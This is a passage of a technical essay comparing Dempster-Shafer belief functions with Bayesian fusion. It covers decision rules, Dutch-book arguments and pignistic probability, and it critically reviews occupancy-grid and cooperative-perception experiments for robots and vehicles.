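| Stop | 1.87 | 2.49 |

Interval dominance removes an action only if its optimistic loss is higher than another action's pessimistic loss. It removes nothing here, since the highest optimistic loss is 1.87 and the lowest pessimistic loss is 2.13.

Maximality removes an action if some other action has a lower expected loss under every probability distribution compatible with the beliefs. Slowing down beats driving on whenever p is above 1/7 (0.143), so maximality removes driving on. Slowing down beats stopping only when p is below 1/3, so both remain. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) gives a worked example in which interval dominance also leaves more options than maximality.

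E-admissibility keeps only the actions that are best under at least one compatible distribution. Here it gives the same answer as maximality, but it can be stricter. If the car could also hand control to a driver at a fixed cost of 2.4, handing over would beat stopping when p is below 0.2 and driving on when p is above 0.24, so it would never beat both at once. With only these three actions, maximality would keep handing over, while E-admissibility would rule it out.

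Interval bound dominance removes an action if another action has lower optimistic and pessimistic losses. This leaves only slowing down, which the weighted criterion also selects for every value of α.

If slowing down is not an option, all four rules leave the car undecided between stopping and driving on. A car can't stay undecided for long, so it needs a default action. But an undecided result shows that another sensor reading could change the best action, and a car with time to spare can wait for one.

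Using compatible distributions to compare actions means interpreting beliefs as probability bounds, an interpretation Shafer rejected. Denœux justifies maximality differently, on the grounds that the preferred action has a lower expected loss even if everything the evidence leaves open is resolved in favour of the other action.

### Belief, betting and Dutch books

Critics have long objected that belief functions guide action poorly because they are not additive. The car's beliefs in "pedestrian" and "not a pedestrian" add up to 0.792. Suppose the car would buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if a proposition is true, at a price equal to its belief in that proposition. Someone could buy both bets from it for 0.792 and collect 1 whatever the object was, so the car would be certain to lose 0.208. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*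 traces the idea to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing. Defenders of the argument conclude that degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability.

Smets accepted that coherent decisions require probabilities, but denied that beliefs do. He distinguished a credal level, where an agent holds beliefs, from a pignistic level, where it uses them to decide. (The names come from the Latin for "I believe" and "a wager".) The car keeps its masses at the credal level and converts them into pignistic probabilities only when it has to act. These probabilities add up to 1, so the Dutch book above is impossible.

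*Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty* (Smets, 2013; first published in 1990) shows that the equal split is the only way to convert beliefs into betting probabilities that meets a few requirements. Suppose a coin decides which of two situations an agent will face. The agent can compute betting probabilities for each situation and average them, or average the beliefs first and then convert them. Smets requires both routes to give the same result, so the conversion must be linear and can treat each mass separately. He also requires that renaming the states makes no difference, that impossible states get 0, and that beliefs which are already probabilities stay unchanged.

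Smets (2005) argued that anyone who accepts expected utility must also accept linearity. Denœux thinks this argument is complex and needs critical re-examination.

Although decisions rest on probabilities, Smets keeps the masses because they matter when new information arrives. Suppose the car learns that the object is not a motorbike. If it updates its masses and then converts them, the pignistic probability of a pedestrian is 0.725. If it converts first and then conditions the probabilities in the ordinary way, it gets 0.239/0.308, or 0.776. Smets recommends updating the masses first.

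The difference makes a Dutch book possible again, through bets placed at different times. At its current probabilities, the car would pay 0.776 for a bet on "pedestrian" that is refunded if the object is a motorbike. If it then learned that the object is not a motorbike, it would sell the same bet for 0.725. It would lose about 0.05 in that case and nothing otherwise, but a small side bet on "motorbike" could make the loss certain. Denœux mentions that Snow disputed in 1998 that Smets's model avoids Dutch books, and that Smets's rebuttal was never published.

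*A behavioral interpretation of belief functions* (2017) answers the original objection without converting beliefs into probabilities. Kerkvliet and Meester read a degree of belief as the highest price at which an agent would buy a bet, and let the selling price be higher. The car would buy a bet on "pedestrian" for at most 0.170 and sell one for at least 0.377. They prove that an agent with coherent prices of this kind never faces a certain loss. The prices must form a probability distribution only if the buying and selling prices are equal, which the usual Dutch-book argument assumes.

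Coherent prices don't always form a belief function, so Kerkvliet and Meester add a condition. Suppose the guaranteed payouts on one list of bets add up to at least as much as those on another, whatever set of states the agent might be certain contains the true one. The agent must then be willing to pay at least as much in total for the first list, buying each bet separately. Buying prices form a belief function exactly when they are coherent and meet this condition. The price of any more complicated bet is then its pessimistic expected value. Kerkvliet and Meester admit that requirements beyond avoiding a certain loss are open to debate.

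This reply shows that non-additive belief is not irrational in itself, but it depends on the agent being free to refuse bets. An agent that buys at 0.170 and sells at 0.377 can decline every offer in between. The car can't decline, because driving on is itself one of the bets. Smets's argument concerns forced choices like this one, so the car still needs a conversion rule or a value for α.

Dutch-book arguments also have a more general weakness, since no bookmaker knows our degrees of belief or can make us bet. A manufacturer's practical concern is that its driving rules might do worse overall than another set whatever the objects turn out to be, and simulations can search directly for a better set.

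### Why normalised plausibility fits Dempster's rule

Dempster's rule multiplies the plausibilities of single states and rescales them. Normalised plausibilities combine in the same way, so the car gets the same result whether it converts each report to normalised plausibilities first or combines the masses first. *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2018) points out that the calculation needs only one multiplication per state.

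Two independent cameras that both report "pedestrian, 0.45" show the contrast. With three types of object, the two orders of calculation give these probabilities of a pedestrian:

| Conversion | One camera | Convert, then multiply and rescale | Combine masses, then convert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised plausibility | 0.476 | 0.623 | 0.623 |
| Pignistic probability | 0.633 | 0.856 | 0.798 |

The pignistic probability of each report already includes a share of the ignorance. Multiplying the two probabilities counts that share twice, which treats the split as evidence. A system that uses pignistic probabilities should therefore send masses between its parts and convert them only at the end. For the car's original two classifiers, both orders happen to give 0.239, because each classifier supports a different single type.

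Cobb and Shenoy conclude in *On Transforming Belief Function Models to Probability Models* (2003) that normalised plausibility is the correct translation of a belief function into a probability. *The intersection probability* (2022) cites Voorbraak's related result that replacing a belief function with its normalised plausibility doesn't change the answer when we combine it with a probability distribution by Dempster's rule. At the junction where 60 per cent of the objects are pedestrians, both calculations give 0.61.

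Normalised plausibility agrees with the combination rule, but it can still be a poor betting probability. For example, if a single report gives "pedestrian" a belief of 0.45 and there are twelve possible object types, the plausibility is 1 for a pedestrian and 0.55 for each of the others. The normalised value for a pedestrian is then 1/(1 + 11 × 0.55), or 0.14, far below the belief of 0.45. If the report is trustworthy in 45 per cent of such cases, at least 45 per cent of these objects are pedestrians, and a car that bets at 0.14 will lose. The pignistic probability here is 0.50, and it always lies between belief and plausibility.

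Cobb and Shenoy reply that values outside the interval are no objection, because reading the interval as probability bounds is inconsistent with Dempster's rule. The value is low because normalised plausibility is what Dempster's rule gives if we add a report that all the listed states are equally likely, and with twelve types that report counts heavily against a pedestrian. Normalised plausibility is therefore a sensible choice when equal frequencies are realistic, or when the car will later multiply the result by the real frequencies. Denœux knows of no argument for basing decisions on it directly. Berlenko and Krinkin found that switching between the two conversions reversed the result of a comparison with Bayesian fusion.

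Both conversions also hide the difference between ignorance and balanced evidence, which is why the two kinds of grid cell had the same probability of 0.5. A car deciding whether to wait for another sensor reading should therefore use the masses as well.

### Caution in the losses or in the standard of evidence

Designers can make the self-driving car more cautious than the driver-assist car by assigning them different losses. Suppose the driver-assist car's loss for a missed warning is only 4, because the driver usually sees the pedestrian, while its loss for a needless alarm is still 3. Its threshold for warning is then 3/7, or about 0.43. At a pignistic probability of 0.239, the self-driving car stops and the driver-assist car gives no warning, although both have the same beliefs. In the multi-layer model, the cars differ instead in their standard of justification, so the driver-assist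 car has no belief in a pedestrian at all.

The main advantage of using losses is that they separate beliefs about the surroundings from judgments about how bad each mistake would be. The two cars can exchange masses, and one car can use different thresholds for honking, slowing down and stopping. Designers can also change a loss without recalculating any beliefs.

A standard of justification also implies a judgement about losses, but leaves it unstated. In the example where a motorbike report with certainty 0.05 contradicts a pedestrian report with certainty 0.99, the alarm stays silent under the strict standard, although Dempster's rule gives a pignistic probability of 0.993 for a pedestrian. At that probability, silence makes sense only if a needless alarm is at least 138 times as bad as a missed pedestrian, a ratio no designer would openly choose.

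Standards work better than losses when the certainties assigned to the evidence are in doubt. If the motorbike classifier's true reliability were 0.3 instead of 0.75, the pignistic probability of a pedestrian would be 0.51, and the driver-assist car should have raised the alarm. Adjusting the losses can't correct this kind of error, but the strict standard gives the same result for both values. Pinto Prieto describes a standard as a requirement on which evidence an agent admits in support of a belief. Some of these requirements are unrelated to losses, such as a court's refusal to use crime statistics against a defendant.

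For the car, it seems better to account for caution about consequences in the losses, and for doubts about a sensor through discounting or a minimum certainty. Designers who combine a strict standard with a high threshold may count the same caution twice. The strict standard also works only if the alarm depends on belief, so it would not work with the pessimistic criterion.

### When a yes-or-no belief is enough

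The topological account determines what the car believes but not how strongly. The car can act on a belief if one action is best in every state the belief leaves open and the belief is reliable enough for the losses involved. The car believes the object is a moving pedestrian or a moving motorbike. It can start tracking the object's path, because tracking is useful in both cases and does little harm if the object turns out to be a crate. It can't decide whether to stop from this belief alone, because the right action differs between the two cases.

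Suppose that no pedestrian report has arrived, and the car believes "dynamic motorbike" from the reports "dynamic" and "motorbike". Driving on is then the best action in the only state it still considers possible. But the belief doesn't depend on how certain the reports are, so the designers need a separate guarantee, which a minimum certainty for reports can provide. If a conclusion follows from independent reports that belong to every maximal consistent family, the other reports can't lower the chance that these reports are trustworthy, and the Dempster-Shafer belief in the conclusion is at least the product of their certainties.

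Driving on requires a probability of at least 10/13, or 0.77, that there is no pedestrian. If each report has a certainty of at least 0.9, a conclusion that needs two reports is guaranteed a belief of at least 0.81. The pessimistic, optimistic, weighted and pignistic criteria would then all have the car drive on, so it can act on the yes-or-no belief without calculating any of them. A conclusion that needs three reports is guaranteed a belief of only 0.73, which is below the threshold, so the car would have to use the numerical values.

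## How belief functions perform against Bayesian fusion in robots and vehicles

A car could also store ordinary probabilities instead of masses and update them by Bayes' rule. Only experiments can show which method performs better. Most quantitative comparisons use occupancy grids, the maps of occupied and free cells that robots and vehicles build from their sensors. A cell in the simplest kind of grid has only two states, so researchers can easily run both methods on the same readings.

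### Two ways to update a cell

A Bayesian map stores one number for each cell, the log-odds

L = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that the cell is occupied. L is 0 when p is 0.5. If a laser beam ends in the cell, the reading is a hit and adds a positive amount to L. If the beam passes through, the reading is a miss and adds a negative amount. Common open-source mapping packages, such as Google Cartographer, work this way. A belief-function map stores the cell's three masses instead and updates them by Dempster's rule.

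Suppose that a single hit gives a probability of 0.7 and a single miss gives 0.3. The pignistic conversion puts 0.4 on "occupied" for a hit and 0.4 on "free" for a miss, and leaves 0.6 as ignorance. The two maps then develop as follows:

| Readings | Bayes | Occupied | Free | Ignorance | Pignistic probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One hit | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
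| Two hits | 0.845 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| One hit, one miss | 0.5 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.429 | 0.5 |
| Ten hits, ten misses | 0.5 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.003 | 0.5 |

The methods agree after one reading because the pignistic conversion makes them agree, but they differ after two hits because the conversion makes each hit weaker evidence under Dempster's rule. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of "occupied" by 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 for each hit. Dempster's rule multiplies plausibilities, and a hit gives "occupied" a plausibility of 1 and "free" a plausibility of 0.6, a ratio of only 1.67. Conflict can't explain the difference, since two hits don't conflict.

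An engineer can choose the masses so that the normalised plausibility of a single hit is 0.7 instead. A hit then puts 0.571 on "occupied" and 0.429 on ignorance. After two hits the ignorance is 0.184, and the normalised plausibility is 1/1.184 = 0.845, the same as with Bayes' rule. The match holds for any sequence of hits and misses because both methods multiply the same ratios. A belief-function map can therefore reproduce a Bayesian map exactly if we only want one probability from each cell.

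In the last two rows, the masses still distinguish a cell with balanced evidence from an unseen one. A Bayesian map can recover much of this distinction by storing the number of readings alongside L. The three cells with a probability of 0.5 would have counts of 0, 2 and 20.

### The controlled comparison of 2026

To test the fusion rules without differences in sensor settings affecting the result, Berlenko and Krinkin used the pignistic conversion to derive the masses for each reading from its Bayesian probability. A hit had log-odds of 2, or an occupancy probability of 0.881, which became a mass of 0.762 on "occupied". A miss had log-odds of −0.5, or an occupancy probability of 0.378, which became a mass of 0.245 on "free".

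They ran the two rules in three settings:

- **One simulated robot** patrolled an area of 50 by 50 metres with rooms, corridors, five fixed obstacles and three moving ones. Its readings grew weaker with distance and at shallow angles.
- **Three simulated robots** explored an area of 20 by 20 metres with errors in their estimates of their own positions. They aligned and merged their maps after meeting. A second version had noisier sensors.
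- **Two recorded data sets** came from robots with laser scanners in the Intel Research Lab and in Building 079 at the University of Freiburg. Four fifths of the scans built the maps, and the rest supplied the true states. The researchers also divided the scans among two or four virtual robots.

Each simulation ran 15 times. The researchers measured the share of cells that the map classified correctly and the sharpness of its edges, meaning how steeply the probability changes at the boundary of an obstacle. They also used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the truth, for which lower is better. In the table, the Bayesian value comes first and the value for Dempster's rule second:

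| Setting | Correct cells, per cent | Edge sharpness | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulated robot | 99.25 / 99.12 | 0.147 / 0.137 | 0.0239 / 0.0295 |
| Three simulated robots | 98.48 / 97.43 | 0.314 / 0.244 | |
| Three robots, noisier sensors | 96.80 / 95.86 | 0.372 / 0.310 | |
| Intel Research Lab | 89.71 / 87.29 | 0.207 / 0.206 | 0.0949 / 0.1110 |
| Freiburg Building 079 | 95.99 / 95.12 | 0.342 / 0.334 | 0.0382 / 0.0463 |

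The Bayesian map scored better on every measure in all 15 runs of every simulation. It also scored better on the recorded data, except that the difference in edge sharpness in the Intel building was not statistically significant. Berlenko and Krinkin call the differences practically small and give their range as 0.001 to 0.022. That range leaves out edge sharpness with three robots, where the gaps were 0.070 and 0.063. In a further test with constant sensor settings and one to five robots, the gap in sharpness was between 0.12 and 0.14.

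In an earlier version of the three-robot experiment, belief functions produced edges 12 per cent sharper than Bayesian fusion did. After the researchers matched the sensor settings and kept the fusion rules the same, belief functions produced edges 22 per cent less sharp. The researchers also report a deficit of 29 per cent for the noisier sensors, but the values in the table give 17 per cent.

The original masses for a hit were 0.75 on "occupied", 0.10 on "free" and 0.15 on ignorance. For a miss, the masses on "occupied" and "free" were swapped. The pignistic probability of occupancy after a hit was 0.825, fairly close to the Bayesian 0.881, but after a miss it was 0.175, compared with the Bayesian 0.378. A single miss was therefore much stronger evidence in the belief-function map, which probably made the map's edges sharper whichever combination rule it used.

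### Why did the Bayesian map win?

Berlenko and Krinkin attribute the gap to the rescaling in Dempster's rule, the division by 1 − K. This is doubtful because rescaling divides the plausibilities of "occupied" and "free" by the same number, which can't change their ratio. The example with two hits also has a gap, even though it has no conflict.

The pignistic conversion is a more likely cause. In their experiment, a hit added 1.43 to the logarithm of the plausibility ratio instead of 2, and a miss subtracted 0.28 instead of 0.5. It therefore takes 5.1 misses to cancel one hit in the belief-function map, compared with four in the Bayesian map. The conversion weakens all the evidence and also makes "occupied" too hard to overturn.

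Their tests with other sensors fit this explanation. When hits and misses were equally strong, so that the conversion weakened both equally, the gap in correct cells shrank to 0.007 percentage points. The gap was largest, at 0.21 percentage points, for the sensor with the strongest readings, where the belief-function map needs 5.4 misses to cancel a hit instead of 4. Removing the upper limit on L made almost no difference. In simulation, Yager's rule, which doesn't rescale, produced edges 24 to 31 per cent less sharp than Dempster's.

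The researchers also repeated the single-robot simulation with masses matched by normalised plausibility. Dempster's rule now had better edge sharpness, by 0.002, and a better Brier score, by 0.008, in all 15 runs. The researchers conclude that Bayes had the better Brier score, but under their own sign convention the difference favours Dempster's rule. The share of correct cells was the same to within 0.0001, as expected, because the two maps put each cell on the same side of 0.5. The other differences must come from the limit on L or from how the researchers converted the final masses back into a probability. For example, a hit whose masses are matched to 0.7 by normalised plausibility has a pignistic probability of 0.786.

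Which method performs better thus depends on the conversion, and neither outcome is evidence about Dempster's rule itself. The experiment is most useful for showing how much the sensor settings can distort a comparison.

### Does the difference affect what the robot does?

To test this, Berlenko and Krinkin planned routes between 500 random pairs of points on maps from the multi-robot simulation. Both kinds of map produced a route for 99.8 per cent of the pairs, and 76 per cent of the routes were identical cell by cell. Clearance from obstacles differed by 0.62 cells on average, or about 6 centimetres, and by at least a full cell in 9 per cent of cases. This would hardly matter for an indoor robot, but it might for a vehicle squeezing through a narrow gap.

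They recommend the Bayesian method for maps with two states per cell, partly because each reading takes only one addition and a check against the limit. They also count three numbers per cell to transmit for belief functions and two for a Bayesian map that stores the number of readings. But the three masses sum to 1, so belief functions also need only two.

All these tests reduce each cell to one probability, so they couldn't reveal any benefit from the gap between belief and plausibility, which a robot could use to keep further away from cells it has barely seen. The recorded data were especially unsuited to detecting such a benefit, because the cells with known true states covered only 13 to 14 per cent of each grid and left out the frontier of the explored area, where ignorance is greatest. The experiment also left out three-dimensional maps, outdoor data, the Dubois-Prade rule and proportional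 conflict redistribution, and its sensor settings weren't calibrated to the actual laser scanners.

### Earlier claims of an advantage

Belief-function grids had a good reputation before 2026, and Berlenko and Krinkin trace three of the claims behind it. In 2011, Julien Moras, Véronique Cherfaoui and Philippe Bonnifait used the conflict between successive readings to find moving objects from a vehicle. They set the Bayesian log-odds and the masses separately, so comparing their maps mixes the effect of the settings with the effect of the rule. Using conflict this way is still a real capability of belief functions. When a Bayesian map compares a new reading with an unseen cell, the probability of disagreement is 0.5, the same as for a cell with balanced evidence, whereas with masses the conflict with an unseen cell is 0.

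vinySLAM (2017), a mapping system for cheap computers such as the Raspberry Pi, was more accurate than its predecessor, tinySLAM. It replaced the single probability in each cell with masses, but it also changed the method for aligning each new scan with the map. Nobody has published a test that separates the two changes. Krinkin was one of the developers of vinySLAM, so this criticism applies to his own earlier work.

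Dominik Nuss and colleagues (2018) extended belief-function grids to scenes with several moving objects and compared their system with a standard Bayesian one. The two systems used different models of what the sensors would detect, so again the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fusion rule.

Some researchers also proposed using ignorance to detect moving objects, expecting contradictory readings to keep it high. Berlenko and Krinkin prove that this can't work with Dempster's rule. By the update formula, each reading multiplies a cell's ignorance by the reading's own ignorance divided by 1 − K. This factor is below 1 for any informative reading with some ignorance, because 1 − K includes all of the reading's ignorance, which never conflicts with anything, plus the parts of the reading that agree with the map. In the example, ignorance falls from 0.6 after a hit to 0.429 after a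 contradictory miss.

Comparisons involving moving objects also depend on how quickly a map discards old evidence. Suppose a parked car produces 500 hits in a cell and then drives away. With the settings of the 2026 experiment and the usual limit of 10 on L, the Bayesian map reaches its limit after five hits, and 20 misses return the cell's probability to 0.5. Dempster's rule has no such limit and would need about 2,550 misses. In single-precision software, the ignorance would round to 0 after roughly 73 hits, and the obstacle could then never disappear. Keeping the ignorance at 0.001 or above avoids this and reduces the number of misses to about 25. Berlenko and Krinkin tried minimum values between 0.001 and 0.05, but none closed the gap in their scores, and 0.05 more than doubled the deficit in edge sharpness.

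### Vehicles that share what they see

The strongest recent result in favour of belief functions comes from a simulated roundabout. In *Multi-Agent Cooperative Camera-Based Semantic Grid Generation*, Caillot, Ouerghi and colleagues (2024) merged camera detections from six roadside cameras and 30 vehicles into a map whose cells were labelled "vehicle", "pedestrian" or "terrain". They scored each class by dividing the number of cells assigned to it in both the map and the ground truth by the number assigned to it in either. The scores for the three classes averaged 59.14 per cent with belief functions and 48.31 per cent with Bayes' rule. For vehicles alone, the scores were 50.55 and 26.21 per cent.

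With one vehicle observing, the two methods scored almost the same, 53.28 and 53.22. The Bayesian score fell as the number of viewpoints increased. With a sound sensor model, extra evidence should improve the score on average, so the fall suggests that something was wrong with the probabilities.

According to the tables of settings, the Bayesian method gave "vehicle" a probability of 1 and the other classes 0 whenever a camera detected a vehicle. The belief-function method assigned masses of 0.3 to "vehicle", 0.1 to "vehicle or pedestrian", 0.1 to "vehicle or terrain" and 0.5 to ignorance. Suppose one car falsely detects a vehicle in an empty cell, and other cars then see bare ground there. Each view of bare ground gives a probability of 0.6 to "terrain" and 0.2 each to "vehicle" and "pedestrian". The Bayesian method multiplies the probabilities, so "terrain" stays at 0 however many cars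 see the ground, and the false vehicle stays on the map. With the belief-function method, two views of bare ground are enough to make "terrain" the most probable class.

The paper's text gives less extreme probabilities for a detected vehicle: 0.85 for "vehicle", 0.10 for "pedestrian" and 0.05 for "terrain". With these, three views of bare ground would have corrected the mistake. The experiment therefore compares cautious masses with probabilities that leave no room for error. A fairer Bayesian version would take its probabilities from the plausibilities of the three classes, 1, 0.6 and 0.6, which rescale to 0.45, 0.27 and 0.27.

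Caillot and colleagues also justify using masses with a case close to the running example. A motorcycle can look like a pedestrian from the front and a vehicle from the side, so a camera's report may deserve some mass on "vehicle or pedestrian". Assigning mass this way makes it easier to write down a sensible sensor model, even if a Bayesian could set up an equivalent one.

Miyata, Miyata and colleagues, in *Sensor Fusion for Cooperative Perception using Distance-weighted Dempster's Rule of Combination*, simulated 16 sensors around a city intersection and gave nearer sensors more influence. They counted a cell as undecided if no state had a mass of at least 0.9. Out of a million cells, their rule left 1,425 undecided in the easiest conditions, and the standard rule left 4,728. In the hardest conditions reported, their rule left 336,247 undecided and the standard rule left 710,003.

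This comparison covers two belief-function methods, with no Bayesian version. The simulated errors grew with distance, which is what the new rule corrects for. Unlike ordinary discounting, the new rule raises each mass to the power of the sensor's weight and rescales the results. Suppose a sensor three times as far away as another reports 0.8 on "occupied", 0.1 on "free" and 0.1 on ignorance. Its weight is 0.25, and its masses become 0.46, 0.27 and 0.27. The rule nearly triples the support for "free", although a sensor's distance is no evidence that a cell is empty. Discounting would have moved mass only to ignorance.

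Bayesian fusion is still used for this task. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Antonopoulos, Bolovinou and colleagues (2026) combined reports from up to six connected vehicles at a roundabout, using simulation and a real vehicle. When the vehicles knew their positions well, the share of occupied cells that the system found rose from 0.82 with one vehicle to 0.94 with six. The area in view increased by 260 per cent.

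The Bayesian system built by Antonopoulos and colleagues has no ignorance mass. Every cell starts at 0.5, and a vehicle that can't see a cell leaves its probability unchanged. Separate checks look for contradictions, such as a vehicle reporting an object it could not have seen from its position, or two vehicles disagreeing about a cell that both can see. A Bayesian system can therefore have conflict alarms, but the designers have to add them. Antonopoulos and colleagues did not test belief functions, so their result shows only that the Bayesian method gains from sharing.

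*Overview on evidential fusion approaches in the context of collaborative perception* (Ben Ayed, Dachraoui and colleagues, 2025) tests several combination rules and a probabilistic method on the same simulated scene. Using the same scene makes the comparison fairer, but the sensor settings must also match.

### Off-road maps and learned evidence

An ignorance mass suits off-road driving because a camera often can't tell grass from mud or shadow. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Semantic Mapping in Off-road Environments with Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, built maps with an evidential neural network and Dempster's rule, and report better results than existing methods where perception is uncertain. Because their system introduced the network and the rule together, the comparison doesn't show which of the two helped.

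*Selective Learnable Discounting in Deep Evidential Semantic Mapping* (2025) adds a small network to this system that recognises blurred or badly lit image regions and reduces the evidence from them. The calibration error, which measures how far the stated confidence is from the actual success rate, fell by 43.1 per cent in the noisy regions and by 75.4 per cent overall. The network found the noisy regions perfectly. However, the test images were synthetic, with noise visible in the colours, and real mud on a lens would be harder to recognise.

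The method multiplies the evidence counts by a factor, which is equivalent to ordinary discounting only if the reliability varies with the amount of evidence. With three classes and a total count of 9, halving the counts is equivalent to discounting with a reliability of 0.8. With a total count of 900, the equivalent reliability is 0.997, so the method barely corrects a very confident network unless the factor is close to 0.

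*EvOcc* (Kälble, Wirges and colleagues, 2025) used belief functions at an earlier stage, to prepare training data for camera-based models. It turned noisy lidar measurements into three-dimensional maps with explicit uncertainty for unseen space and contradictory measurements. The maps scored at least 15.8 per cent better than the alternatives, and the trained model scored 5.5 per cent better. The method also included a new training objective, so the model's improvement reflects both the maps and the objective. Still, this use seems promising, because labelling a region as unseen prevents the model from learning that it is empty.

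### Topological methods on machines

None of these trials used a topological model of evidence. The closest to a test on a machine is the fault-finding demonstration by Compagno, Kalo and Groth, which implements the multi-layer model.

Occupancy grids would be a hard first application for topological models, because a cell may receive hundreds of readings and a single contradictory one removes a topological belief. When Berlenko and Krinkin divided the Intel scans between two virtual robots, the two maps conflicted to some degree in 35 per cent of the cells at the edges of obstacles, compared with 13 per cent for the Freiburg building. A topological map would contain no belief about any of the conflicting cells.

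It would be more sensible to let each sensor accumulate its own readings first and report "occupied" or "free" only when its probability passes a cut-off. The topological model would then combine a few reports per cell instead of hundreds. The experiment could compare the model with a Bayesian map by how many cells each leaves undecided and how often each is wrong about the rest.

### Checking a claimed advantage

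Anyone reading a claim that belief functions beat Bayesian fusion, or the reverse, can check the following:

1. **Do both methods draw the same conclusion from a single reading?** Compare misses as well as hits, and find out which conversion the researchers used. If the result changes with the conversion, it says little about the fusion rule.
2. **Does either method use a probability or plausibility of 0?** If so, one false reading can outweigh any number of correct ones.
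3. **Did only the fusion rule change?** A new neural network, alignment method or training objective could explain the improvement.
4. **Do the maps forget at the same rate?** A limit on the log-odds and a minimum ignorance should allow a cell to change its state after a similar number of readings.
5. **Is there a Bayesian version at all?** An improved form of Dempster's rule may beat the standard form and still lose to a well-calibrated Bayesian method.
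6. **Did the simulation build in the assumption that the method exploits?** Recorded data from a different sensor or place make a better test.
7. **How large is the gain in absolute terms?** The 22 per cent improvement at the simulated roundabout is a rise of 10.8 percentage points, and a difference in map quality may leave the planned route unchanged.
8. **Does the measure use what the masses add?** If belief functions are supposed to help with unseen cells, the test should include unseen cells and record what the machine does about them, such as slowing down or looking again.
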